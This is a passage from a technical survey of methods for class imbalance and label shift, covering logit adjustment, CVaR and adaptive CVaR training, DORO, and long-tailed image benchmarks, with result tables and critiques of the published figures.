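Menon and colleagues propose two versions of logit adjustment. The first adds a constant to the scores inside the loss, and its effect fades as the scores keep growing during training, as happens with re-weighting. Their proof that this version minimises the balanced error assumes unlimited data, where the classes usually overlap and the best scores are finite. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, therefore study the second version, which corrects the scores after training.

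They also examine class-dependent temperature, which divides each class's logit by its own constant. This has no effect on the limiting classifier with two classes, but with three or more it may fail to fit the training data, and for some class sizes its worst-class error is close to 50% while that of margin adjustment is close to zero. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* combines these multiplicative factors with additive logit adjustments in its vector-scaling loss. Its theory covers two classes, and Mor and Carmon point out that the two-class loss it analyses is margin adjustment.

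### What the lasting effect is worth

Mor and Carmon derive error rates for these methods when each class is a Gaussian cloud around its own centre and there are far more features than examples. In the limit of long training, the classifier for a rare class picks up mostly noise from the common examples. The table uses their formulas to give the error on the worse of two classes, with no intercept and equal signal strength (0.25 in their units).

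| Method | 900 As, 100 Bs | 9,000 As, 100 Bs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin (the limit of average-loss training, re-weighting and up-sampling) | 21% | 40% |
| Down-sampling to 100 As | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Margin adjustment, best δ | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Maximum margin, then the best correction to the scores | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Down-sampling helps so much here because adding As makes the maximum-margin classifier worse. But down-sampling still does worse than either method that keeps all the As and corrects for their number. If the model also learns an intercept, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies every example of the worst class in the limit of many features.

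Correcting the scores after training is best in this table for the same reason that moving the threshold was best in the previous section's last-layer example. Mor and Carmon prove that a well-chosen correction is at least as good as margin adjustment whenever all classes have equally strong signals. If the rare classes have stronger signals, margin adjustment often does better.

The usual logarithmic rule assumes calibrated probabilities, but in this model the best correction is proportional to class size. With two classes, the rules differ only by a scale factor, which can be tuned on held-out data, but with more classes the relative sizes of the corrections also differ.

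On simulated data with 100,000 features, the formulas matched the measured errors closely. Mor and Carmon also used CIFAR10 images with class sizes from 500 down to 5. They trained a kernel classifier (a non-linear method based on similarity between examples) on features from the pre-trained image model CLIP, and the recommended settings were close to the best. When they fine-tuned all of CLIP, the agreement was only partial. Class-dependent temperature did about as well as margin adjustment but was more sensitive to tuning. The correction proportional to class size was slightly better than the logarithmic one with ten classes, but worse in the two tests with fewer classes.

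## A direct comparison on tabular data: CVaR training against up-sampling

Curi and colleagues trained the same classifiers with CVaR, with up-sampling and with both, on eight sets of tabular data (tables such as census or credit records). The classifiers are logistic regressions, which usually cannot fit every training example, so the comparison mostly avoids the problem described in the previous section, where the effect of sampling rates fades during long training.

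### Why the usual CVaR training is noisy

The usual way to minimise CVaR is the truncated loss introduced earlier, which works badly with small random batches. In their tests without a shift, Curi and colleagues used α = 0.01. A batch of 64 examples then contains 0.64 examples above the threshold on average, and 53% of batches contain none. When one does appear, the factor 1/α multiplies its gradient by 100.

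Training only on examples from the worst fraction α, with the loss unscaled, would give the same expected gradient as truncated CVaR, but the expected squared gradient would be only α times as large. Up-sampling differs from re-weighting in the same way, so truncated CVaR has the weakness of re-weighting in an extreme form.

With this noise, training on the truncated loss often ended in numerical overflow, so Curi and colleagues had to lower the learning rate. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where the ten classes are equally common, average-loss training reached 85% training accuracy in 9 epochs, while training on the truncated loss never exceeded 70%.

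### A sampler that plays against the learner

Their alternative, Ada-CVaR (adaptive CVaR from here on), treats training as a game. A sampler chooses which examples to show and tries to make the loss high, while a learner adjusts the model to make it low. The sampler keeps a weight w for every example, starting at 1, and each round has three steps:

1. The sampler draws an example i with probability q_i, which depends on the weights.
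2. The learner takes an ordinary gradient step on that example, with an unscaled loss.
3. The sampler multiplies w_i by exp(η × loss / q_i), where η is its own learning rate.

Dividing by q_i compensates for the fact that an example with a low q_i rarely gets a chance to raise its weight.

The sampler needs a cap because CVaR allows no example to become more than 1/α times as likely as before. Without a cap, the sampler would show the single worst example over and over. For large data sets, the method computes p_i = c w_i / (1 + c w_i), choosing c so that the p_i add up to αN, where N is the number of examples, and sets q_i = p_i / (αN). Since p_i can't exceed 1, q_i can't exceed 1/(αN).

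With 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, every p_i starts at 0.1 and every q_i at 0.001. If one example's weight grows to 81 while the others stay near 1, its p_i rises to 0.9, and the sampler draws it nine times as often as at the start. A larger weight can raise this to at most ten times.

Up-sampling the 900/100 data to an even mix draws each B example five times as often as uniform sampling does. The class counts set this rate, so it stays the same throughout training. Adaptive CVaR finds the hard examples by their losses, so it needs no class counts or group labels.

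Curi and colleagues prove that after T rounds the model's CVaR on the training data exceeds the lowest possible value by a term of order √(N log N / T). With 1,000 examples, T must be well above 6,900 for this term to be small. The proof assumes a learner that can nearly minimise any weighted average loss, which is realistic for logistic regression but not guaranteed for deep networks.

### Near-uniform predictions

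CVaR has another problem besides noisy gradients. When the classes overlap, the CVaR of the log loss is often lowest for a model that gives the classes similar probabilities. The table shows results on two of the eight data sets, with no shift between training and test data. Adult contains census records labelled by whether income is above or below $50,000, and Phoneme contains speech sounds.

| Training | Adult: accuracy | Adult: average log loss | Adult: CVaR | Phoneme: accuracy | Phoneme: average log loss | Phoneme: CVaR |
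|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 85% | 0.32 | 3.13 | 76% | 0.47 | 2.63 |
| Truncated CVaR | 71% | 0.69 | 0.70 | 47% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Adaptive CVaR | 85% | 0.37 | 1.95 | 75% | 0.64 | 0.83 |

On both data sets, truncated CVaR training produced a model very close to one that always gives each class a probability of 50%, which has a constant log loss of 0.693. The trained model has by far the lowest CVaR, so training achieved its objective, but on Phoneme it classifies worse than random guessing.

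A short calculation shows when this happens. Suppose a model gives its chosen class a probability c on every input and is wrong on a share e of them, with e below α. The worst fraction α then consists of all the errors plus some correct answers, and

CVaR = (e/α) × (−log(1 − c)) + (1 − e/α) × (−log c).

The best confidence c is 1 − e/α, where e is the error rate, as long as that is above 50%. With α = 0.1 and an error rate of 2%, the best confidence is 80%, although the model is right 98% of the time. At an error rate of 5% or more, it is 50%. With α = 0.01, it falls to 50% at an error rate of only 0.5%, and on Phoneme even the average-loss model is wrong 24% of the time.

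Real inputs vary in difficulty, and a model can stay confident on easy ones. But the truncated loss doesn't reward that confidence, because the losses on easy examples are below the threshold. Where the best probability is 50%, noise determines which class gets a slightly higher probability.

Mean accuracy over the eight data sets was 80% with average loss, 80% with adaptive CVaR and 66% with truncated CVaR. Adaptive CVaR probably kept its accuracy because it stopped short of the CVaR optimum. The experimenters chose each method's settings by validation accuracy, and the options for adaptive CVaR's sampler included mixing its distribution with a uniform one, which keeps the method closer to average-loss training.

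At the opposite extreme, the model fits nearly everything. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that if at least a share 1 − α of the losses are zero, CVaR equals the average loss divided by α, so minimising one is the same as minimising the other. CVaR training can therefore differ usefully from average-loss training only when the model makes a fair number of mistakes, but not so many that hedging is the best response.

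### Three shifts on eight data sets

Curi and colleagues then changed the class mix in three ways:

- **Training mix shifted.** They discarded examples of the majority class until it made up only 10% of the training data, and left the test set alone.
- **Test mix shifted.** They left the training set alone and gave the test set a ratio of 1 to 10.
- **Both shifted.** The training set had a ratio of 1 to 10 and the test set 1 to 100.

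For the first design, they predicted that up-sampling would do better than CVaR alone when the test set is balanced, because CVaR also optimizes for far worse mixes, like those in the three-model example.

The next table gives the mean accuracy over the eight data sets, recomputed from the published results.

| Training | Training mix shifted | Test mix shifted | Both shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 51% | 59% | 66% |
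| Average loss + up-sampling | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Truncated CVaR | 55% | 60% | 64% |
| Truncated CVaR + up-sampling | 59% | 60% | 65% |
| Adaptive CVaR | 62% | 65% | 89% |
| Adaptive CVaR + up-sampling | 68% | 65% | 72% |

With the training mix shifted, up-sampling alone (57%) beat truncated CVaR (55%), but adaptive CVaR (62%) beat both, so the prediction appears to have failed. Curi and colleagues call up-sampling alone and adaptive CVaR comparable, which is fair, because the whole gap between them comes from two data sets. Adaptive CVaR scored 84% on Splice (gene sequences) and 68% on Australian (credit applications), against 61% and 54% for up-sampling alone. Both methods averaged 57% on the other six data sets.

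Combining up-sampling with adaptive CVaR worked best, and was more accurate than adaptive CVaR alone on seven of the eight data sets. This makes sense if up-sampling handles the foreseeable change in class mix and CVaR guards against departures from that mix. Curi and colleagues suggest using a larger α with up-sampling, since the uncertainty set no longer has to include the even mix.

Adult was the exception. Up-sampling lowered adaptive CVaR's accuracy on it from 65% to 51%, with a log loss of 0.69, so the adaptive method can also end up making near-uniform predictions. When the test mix was shifted, it did so on Adult, Phoneme and Titanic (passenger records with survival as the label), even without up-sampling.

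When both mixes were shifted, up-sampling cut adaptive CVaR from 89% to 72%. The odds correction predicts this drop. The training odds were 10 to 1 and the test odds 100 to 1, so the right correction was to multiply the odds of the common class by 10, but up-sampling divided them by 10.

### How far to trust these figures

Adaptive CVaR's 89% accuracy is 10 points below that of a classifier that always predicts the common class. On a test set with a ratio of 100 to 1, such a classifier scores 99%. Balanced accuracy would have shown whether the model had learned anything about the rare class.

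The 66% accuracy for average-loss training is stranger. Curi and colleagues describe the test set as even more imbalanced than the training set, which implies that the same class is more common in both. A logistic regression trained on ten times as many examples of this class as of the other should strongly favour it and score far above 66%. Up-sampling should then have lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose by a point.

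The published log losses for average-loss training have an odd pattern too. Averaged over the data sets, they fall steadily through the six sets of results in the order of printing: 0.83, 0.75, 0.72, 0.70, 0.63 and 0.60. Running averages would look like this, with each figure pooling the results before it. If that is what happened, one can undo the pooling and recover these accuracies:

| Average-loss training, if the figures are running averages | Without up-sampling | With up-sampling |
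|---|---|---|
| Training mix shifted | 51% | 64% |
| Test mix shifted | 63% | 64% |
| Both shifted | 87% | 73% |

Under this reading, up-sampling alone narrowly beats adaptive CVaR when the training mix is shifted, as Curi and colleagues predicted. When both mixes are shifted, up-sampling hurts average-loss training, as expected, and adaptive CVaR's lead shrinks from 23 points to 2. This reading is a guess from the pattern of the numbers, and the paper contains no direct evidence for it. Rerunning the published code would show whether it is correct.

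Each result is an average over five random seeds, and for average-loss training the standard deviation was mostly 0.2 to 0.3, which is larger than nearly every difference of interest. Adaptive CVaR varied much less between seeds on most data sets, which is a point in its favour.

The "balanced" test set also wasn't always balanced. German, another credit data set, has 700 good borrowers and 300 bad ones. After the shift, good borrowers made up 10% of the training data but still about 70% of the test set. The right weight for a good borrower relative to a bad one was therefore 21, but up-sampling to an even mix gave 9. Adaptive CVaR with up-sampling scored 58% on this set, the best result of any method, while always answering "good" would have scored about 70%. The study therefore tests up-sampling with a somewhat wrong guess about the test mix, which may be more realistic but isn't the case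 in the prediction.

Curi and colleagues do not say whether they shifted the validation sets they used for tuning. If those sets kept the original mix, every method in the first design was tuned on data similar to the test data.

### Outliers

CVaR training is also sensitive to wrong labels, because they produce high losses. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 training examples are mislabeled and the model gets the other 950 right. The mislabeled examples get 5% of the weight in average-loss training, but half of it in CVaR training with α = 0.1.

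In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested CVaR training on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. They trained a small network on 5,049 records. CVaR training had lower accuracy than average-loss training, both overall and on the worst of four demographic groups, and its accuracy fluctuated from epoch to epoch. They then removed the 200 records with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining records, CVaR training was stable and accurate. Flipping 20% of the labels in this cleaned set harmed average-loss training slightly and CVaR training badly.

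The flipped labels are stronger evidence than the results after removing the worst-fitted fifth of the data. Removing those records makes any task easier, and nobody checked whether they contained errors or merely described unusual people.

Their method, DORO, drops the fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses and applies CVaR to the rest. In a batch of 1,000 examples, with ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, it discards the 10 highest losses and averages the next 99. The table gives worst-group accuracy on COMPAS and two much larger datasets, CelebA (photographs) and CivilComments (online comments labelled as toxic or not).

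| Data set | Average loss | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Plain CVaR helped only on CelebA, where it also cut average accuracy from 95% to 83%. DORO did better than plain CVaR on every dataset, but on COMPAS it only slightly outperformed average-loss training.

Zhai and colleagues chose the model, α and ε by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. CVaR is supposed to work without such labels, so the results show how well it can do with extra information. All their attempts to choose a model without group labels failed. The choice matters a great deal because, on CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs was 21 points for CVaR training, against 9 for average-loss training and 17 with DORO.

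The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, so a formal guarantee for it needs α = 0.008. The best result with DORO came at α = 0.25, which lets a group become at most four times as common. The worst-case guarantee therefore does not explain any effect CVaR has on the small groups at that setting. Zhai and colleagues did not compare their methods with up-sampling or any other balancing.

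DORO has a guarantee against a small share of arbitrary outliers, provided the losses on clean data are not too spread out. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that this condition is stricter than it looks. When estimating a mean, for example, bounding the 2k-th moment of the loss amounts to bounding the 4k-th moment of the data, which rules out many heavy-tailed distributions. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) applies trimming and CVaR together to models that predict the time until an event such as death.

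### Later tests against balancing

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) gives the most useful recent comparison. It uses five tabular data sets, including Adult, and defines groups by pairing the class with an attribute such as sex or age. It tests ordinary networks as well as TabPFN and TabICL, which are pre-trained models that take the labelled training rows as context and predict the labels of new rows.

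| Method | Group labels used in training | Mean accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, average loss | No | 72.1% | 44.7% |
| Neural network, CVaR | No | 69.1% | 45.6% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | No | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| TabPFN, fine-tuned | No | 73.9% | 48.0% |
| TabPFN, fine-tuned with class weights | No | 73.7% | 48.4% |
| TabICL | No | 73.6% | 47.5% |
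| Neural network, group DRO | Yes | 76.5% | 71.8% |
| TabICL, context balanced by group | Yes | 80.1% | 72.0% |

CVaR training raised worst-group accuracy by one point and lowered mean accuracy by three. Worst-group accuracy rose on three data sets and fell on two. Kim and colleagues took the CVaR results from an earlier study with the same network design and ran the average-loss network themselves, so a one-point difference is not evidence of a real effect. Class weights did no better. One possible reason is that TabPFN computes the probability of a class from its attention to context rows with that label, and weighting the loss does not change the imbalance in the context.

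Knowing the groups improved results by about 25 points. With that knowledge, it made little difference whether a method used worst-case training or showed the model equal numbers of examples from each group. The two results come from different kinds of model, so we can't tell from them which remedy is better.

Missing group labels can be guessed by clustering the examples within each class. Kim and colleagues did this for TabPFN, applied group DRO to the clusters, and reached 72.6%. For ordinary networks, group DRO on clusters reached 62.9%, while a method that draws clusters in inverse proportion to their size reached 52.0%. This favours worst-case training, but the two methods formed their clusters differently. The advantage was also fragile. With four or more clusters per class instead of two, the group DRO result for ordinary networks fell below 50%.

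Kim and colleagues also report results on US census income data from three states. CVaR raised mean worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 66.4% when training and test data came from the same state, but lowered it from 62.6% to 60.9% when they came from different states. States may differ in more than their group shares, including in how income depends on a person's characteristics. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which studies such differences, cites earlier findings that DRO methods do little against real shifts in tabular data.

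Worst-case training has two practical obstacles on tabular data. DRO losses need a model that gradient steps can train, so they don't fit the usual training of decision trees (*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, 2022). Up-sampling works with any learner, and in the table XGBoost matched the CVaR network without any rebalancing. Worst-case training can also require too much computation. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) includes a method that trains against the worst class mix, but it needs a separate gradient for every example, which made it impractical on the benchmark's largest data sets.

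Combining the two remedies has worked better than CVaR alone. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) tests a DRO method on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10. The method penalises example weights for straying from a reference distribution, and replacing the usual uniform reference with the up-sampling frequencies improved the results significantly. As in the tests of Curi and colleagues, worst-case training did better when it started from a balanced mix than when it had to find one itself.

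## Image experiments in which the test set is balanced by design

In the tabular experiments, it was often unclear which class mix to train for. In the standard image benchmarks, the test mix is known because experimenters make the training set very imbalanced but keep the test set balanced. Plain accuracy therefore equals balanced accuracy, and every method can use the correct test mix.

### Long-tailed versions of CIFAR and ImageNet

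The usual way to make CIFAR training data imbalanced comes from *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019). CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in each of its 100 classes, and the method makes each class smaller than the one before by a constant factor. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the largest class keeps its 500 images, the smallest keeps five, and the training set falls from 50,000 images to under 11,000. The test set keeps 100 images per class. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2019) adds a "step" version, in which half the classes keep all their images and the rest are cut to the same small size.

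*Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019) introduced ImageNet-LT, whose class sizes are drawn from a Pareto distribution. It has 115,800 training images in 1,000 classes, with between 5 and 1,280 images per class. Its test set is the original ImageNet validation set, which has 50 images per class. Places-LT is built the same way for 365 kinds of scene. iNaturalist 2018 has 437,513 photographs of 8,142 species and is naturally imbalanced, with 500 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest, but its evaluation set is also balanced.

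Researchers make the artificial training sets by randomly choosing which images of each class to keep, so the change from training to test is an exact label shift. Because the test set is balanced, its class proportions are known and the weights don't have to be estimated. Cao and colleagues explicitly assume that the test proportions are known, and contrast this with DRO, which assumes only a bound on the size of the shift.

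ImageNet-LT's validation set has 20 images per class, four times as many as its rarest classes have for training. *Rethinking Class-Balanced Methods for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2020) likewise sets aside ten images per class as a development set. A practitioner who had those images would probably add them to the training set.

### Weighting or sampling from the start

The simplest schedule rebalances from the first training step. The class-balanced loss sets a class's weight to 1/E, where E = (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β) and n is the number of images in the class. The idea is that each additional image is more likely to resemble one already in the set. E is called the "effective number" of images, but it is different from the effective sample size in earlier sections. The weights are equal when β = 0 and approach inverse class frequency as β approaches 1.

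At an imbalance ratio of 100, the best β was 0.9999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100. The first value weights an image from the rarest class 79 times as heavily as one from the most common class, and the second only 2.4 times as heavily. The error rate fell from 29.6% to 25.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.7% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100, though part of each gain may come from a change of loss function. Weights close to inverse frequency made results on CIFAR-100 worse, which fits the limited-data theory, since its rarest class has only five images, too few to support a weight of 100.

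The table shows the error rates that Cao and colleagues report for several schedules at an imbalance ratio of 100. The rows for rebalancing from the start use the class-balanced formula.

| Training | CIFAR-10, long-tailed | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, long-tailed | CIFAR-100, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 29.6% | 36.7% | 61.7% | 61.5% |
| Up-sampling from the start | 29.5% | 38.1% | 66.6% | 66.2% |
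| Re-weighting from the start | 27.6% | 38.1% | 66.0% | 78.7% |
| Deferred up-sampling | 25.5% | 28.0% | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Deferred re-weighting | 25.1% | 28.4% | 59.3% | 58.9% |
| Margin loss, deferred re-weighting | 23.0% | 23.1% | 58.0% | 54.6% |

Rebalancing from the start of training clearly helped in only one of the eight cases. On the long-tailed CIFAR-100 data, fully balanced sampling would show each of the five images in the rarest class about 22 times per epoch, so the network could memorise them. On CIFAR-10 with step imbalance, Cao and colleagues found that up-sampling over-fitted the rare classes, while re-weighting under-fitted.

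They got different results on a two-class problem with a milder imbalance, where they removed 90% of the negative reviews from IMDB, a set of film reviews, and trained a small recurrent network. The average of the two class errors was 36.8% with average loss, 26.5% with up-sampling and 23.7% with re-weighting. All the remedies helped, and re-weighting beat up-sampling, whereas up-sampling did better in the bank-marketing experiment described earlier.

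### Deferred rebalancing

Cao and colleagues instead train on the plain average loss until the learning rate drops, at epoch 160 of 200 on CIFAR, and rebalance only after that. This beat both using the average loss throughout and rebalancing from the start in every column of the table.

Re-weighting and up-sampling performed about equally in the second stage. Over eight settings (two datasets, two shapes of imbalance, and ratios of 10 and 100), the gap never exceeded 0.43 percentage points, and re-weighting was ahead in six. Cao and colleagues explain that the second stage uses small steps that hardly move the network and mostly readjust the boundaries between classes. The small gap also fits the theory of gradient noise, in which heavy weights do the most damage at high learning rates. Runs that re-weighted from the start needed a warm-up period with a low learning rate, which made no difference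 to the other methods.

To see what the first stage contributes, they took networks trained to the point just before the drop and fitted a new linear classifier to their features on part of the balanced validation set. Features from average-loss training gave lower error on the rest of that set than features from re-weighting or up-sampling. They still say the reasons for the schedule's success are not fully clear.

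The last row of the table adds a margin loss. Cao and colleagues start from a bound on the balanced error that, for two classes, is proportional to

1/(γ_A √n_A) + 1/(γ_B √n_B),

where γ is a class's margin (the distance from the boundary to its nearest training example) and n its size. Moving the boundary trades one margin against the other and keeps their sum fixed. The bound is lowest when each margin is proportional to 1/n^(1/4). On the 900/100 data, the Bs should then have 1.73 times the margin of the As. The loss pursues this by subtracting a constant, larger for rarer classes, from the score of the true class during training. On iNaturalist, the error was 42.9% with average loss, 36.3% with deferred re-weighting, 35.4% with the margin loss and 32.0% with both.

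### Separate training of features and classifier

If the second stage mostly moves boundaries, one can freeze the rest of the network. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) train a network on the uneven data for 90 epochs, then discard its last layer and train a new one for ten epochs, drawing every class equally often. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-LT for a ResNeXt-50 network. Common classes have more than 100 training images and rare ones fewer than 20.

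| Training | Common | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Up-sampling from the start | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Square-root up-sampling | 64.3% | 41.2% | 17.0% | 46.8% |
| Gradual move to full up-sampling | 61.9% | 43.2% | 19.4% | 47.2% |
| Average loss, then retrain the whole network | 55.4% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 46.3% |
| Average loss, then retrain the last layer | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |

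Retraining only the last layer beat the best schedule that trained all layers together by 2.3 points. It more than tripled accuracy on rare classes relative to training on average loss, but accuracy on common classes fell 4.4 points. When Kang and colleagues also varied the sampling in the first stage, features learned with unmodified sampling gave the best overall accuracy.

They also rebalanced the last layer without further training. After average-loss training, a class with more images tends to have a longer weight vector and so higher scores. Dividing each vector by a power of its length gave 49.4% accuracy. The power sets the trade-off between common and rare classes. With a tuned power, this rescaling works well here, although it is one of the inconsistent methods mentioned earlier.

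The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) describes several later methods that kept the two stages and improved the second. Together with Cao and colleagues' results, these experiments suggest that most of the harm from imbalance occurs in the last layer, at least when the network is trained from scratch on images of this kind.

### Logit adjustment on the same benchmarks

Logit adjustment moves the boundaries using the odds correction derived earlier. Menon and colleagues tested it with an even class mix as the target. The table gives the balanced error they measured, averaged over five runs.

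| Benchmark | Average loss | Correction after training | Correction inside the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ratio 100 | 27.2% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ratio 100 | 61.6% | 58.2% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet-LT | 53.1% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 38.7% | 34.0% | 33.6% |

A correction that needs no extra training therefore achieved most of the gain. On the two CIFAR sets, the version inside the loss also had a lower error than the margin loss with deferred re-weighting, but on iNaturalist its error was higher, at 33.6% against 32.0%. Average-loss training had a 2.5-point lower error on CIFAR-10 here than in Cao and colleagues' experiments, so small differences between the two papers mean little.

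*Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition* (Zhang, Hooi and colleagues, 2021) reports results for several of these methods on ImageNet-LT with the same type of network. Training on the average loss gave 48.0% accuracy, rescaling the last layer gave 50.8%, and the logit-adjusted loss (there called balanced softmax) gave 52.3%.

Scaling the correction by a factor τ can help. On CIFAR-10, when the correction was applied after training, the best τ cut the error from 22.6% to 19.1%. But *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) proves that the version inside the loss is consistent for the balanced error only at τ = 1. A tuned τ therefore compensates for errors in the network's probabilities, and its value cannot be derived from the test mix.

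*Prior2Posterior* corrects for the model's own bias instead of using the training shares. It averages the probability that the model gives each class over inputs with the same class mix as the test data, then divides the model's probabilities by that average. If a model gives a class 12% on average and the class makes up 10% of the test data, the model's probabilities for that class are multiplied by 10/12. Applied to models that other methods had already rebalanced, this added 0.2 to 1.5 points on ImageNet-LT and 0.4 to 1.7 on iNaturalist, so standard rebalancing had left a small bias.

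### Pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the leading methods no longer learn their features from the long-tailed data. They start from foundation models such as CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) treats comparison among CLIP-based methods as a standard protocol. One of them, LIFT (*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*), freezes most of the network and tunes a small set of parameters, because heavy fine-tuning on long-tailed data distorts the features.

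Rebalancing has a large effect on rare classes. On Places-LT, Kang and colleagues got 8.2% accuracy on rare classes with average loss and 31.8% with their best rebalancing method. *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) reports 53.8% on rare classes, with the closest competing method only 2.9 points behind. On ImageNet-LT, its method beats the best earlier one by half a point overall.

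*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) argues that such scores do not show progress on long-tailed learning, because CLIP has already seen many examples of the rare classes. The objection is fair as a point about benchmarks. Pretraining adds examples of the rare classes, which the limited-data theory predicts will help most. The objection also applies in part to older results, because even in 2019 Places-LT experiments usually started from a network pretrained on the full, balanced ImageNet.

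The gain depends on what the pretraining covered. *SciLT* (2026) finds large improvements on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, mostly on rare classes, but only marginal ones on iNaturalist, where accuracy on common classes fell slightly below that of a model trained from scratch. iNaturalist has 8,142 species, and telling them apart takes finer distinctions than most web captions make, so rebalancing the available labels still matters for specialised images.

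Methods that use pretrained models still use rebalancing. The LIFT paper describes the logit-adjusted loss as widely used. This loss assumes that images within each class have the same distribution in training and test data. The paper warns that this assumption can fail in practice, because a few training images of a rare class represent its test images poorly.

### A permuted test mix

All of these rankings hold for an even test set. Cao and colleagues also tried an uneven one on CIFAR-10, with the same kind of imbalance as the training set but with the common classes shuffled. They gave their method the test mix and made each class's margin proportional to (test count / training count)^(1/4). On the 900/100 data with a 70/30 test mix, for example, the Bs would get 1.4 times the margin of the As, compared with 1.73 times for an even mix.

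When the training and test sets were both long-tailed with an imbalance ratio of 100, the error rates for two random shuffles were 31.0% and 28.5% with average loss, 20.9% and 26.2% with class-balanced re-weighting, and 14.4% and 13.0% with the adapted margin loss and deferred re-weighting. This last combination reduced error by about 16 points relative to average loss, compared with 6.7 points on the balanced test set.

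That comparison does not isolate the value of knowing the mix, because the winning method also had a different loss and schedule, and Cao and colleagues did not run it with an even mix assumed. Two shuffles are also a small sample, as the five-point gap between the re-weighting results shows.

### How much knowledge of the mix is worth

Zhang and colleagues motivate their experiments with a self-driving car that learned from city data, in which pedestrians are common and fallen rocks rare, and then drives in the mountains. They build test sets in which the classes are equally common, have the same order of frequency as in the training set ("forward"), or have the reverse order ("backward"). The forward and backward sets have imbalance ratios from 2 to 50.

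One method, LADE, was run both with and without the test set's class proportions. LADE corrects its predictions for these proportions when it has them and otherwise assumes that all classes are equally common. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-LT.

| Test mix | Average loss | Logit-adjusted loss | LADE, even mix assumed | LADE, true mix supplied | SADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, 50 to 1 | 66.1% | 63.2% | 63.4% | 65.8% | 69.4% |
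| Forward, 10 to 1 | 60.3% | 59.5% | 59.9% | 60.6% | 65.4% |
| Even | 48.0% | 52.3% | 52.3% | 52.3% | 58.8% |
| Backward, 10 to 1 | 34.9% | 45.0% | 44.9% | 48.6% | 54.5% |
| Backward, 50 to 1 | 27.6% | 40.8% | 40.7% | 49.2% | 53.1% |

Knowing the mix improved results by 8.5 points at the backward extreme and 2.4 at the forward extreme, but made no difference on the even set. The gains at the backward and forward extremes were 7.6 and 6.6 points on CIFAR-100, and 7.3 and 3.5 on Places-LT. For test ratios of 5 or less in either direction, the gain on these three datasets never exceeded 2.3 points. A practitioner who expects a moderately uneven mix therefore loses little by assuming an even one.

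The table also shows that balancing can hurt. On ImageNet-LT, where the training ratio is 256, average loss beat the logit-adjusted loss at a forward test ratio of 10 but lost to it at 5. Balancing therefore began to help somewhere between those two test ratios.

SADE, Zhang and colleagues' own method, receives no test mix. It has three experts, which are classifiers with a shared lower network:

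1. The forward expert trains on the ordinary loss and suits the training mix.
2. The uniform expert trains on the logit-adjusted loss and suits an even mix.
3. The backward expert trains on a loss adjusted for the reversed mix.

At test time, SADE makes two randomly altered copies of each unlabelled test image and adjusts the weights of the experts to make the combined predictions for the two copies agree as closely as possible. This works because an expert tends to be more consistent on the classes it is good at. The weights of the forward, uniform and backward experts became 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13 on the forward set with a ratio of 50, and 0.17, 0.27 and 0.56 on the backward set. Compared with equal weights, the adjustment added 3.9 points on the forward set, 3.3 on the backward set, and nothing on the even set.

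Zhang and colleagues stress that SADE beats LADE even when LADE is given the true class mix. Much of this lead comes from combining three classifiers, since SADE is also 6.5 points ahead on the even test set, where knowing the mix doesn't help. The lead shrinks to 3.6 and 3.9 points at the two extreme mixes, so LADE still seems to gain information from the true mix that SADE does not recover.

Estimating the class shares from the same model's predictions on the test images and correcting for them raised accuracy from 65.5% to 69.1% on the most forward set, but lowered it from 58.8% to 53.3% on the even set and from 49.8% to 36.8% on the most backward one. The model recognises many of the 1,000 classes poorly, so its estimates of their shares can be bad enough that correcting for them lowers accuracy.

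### The missing worst-case comparison

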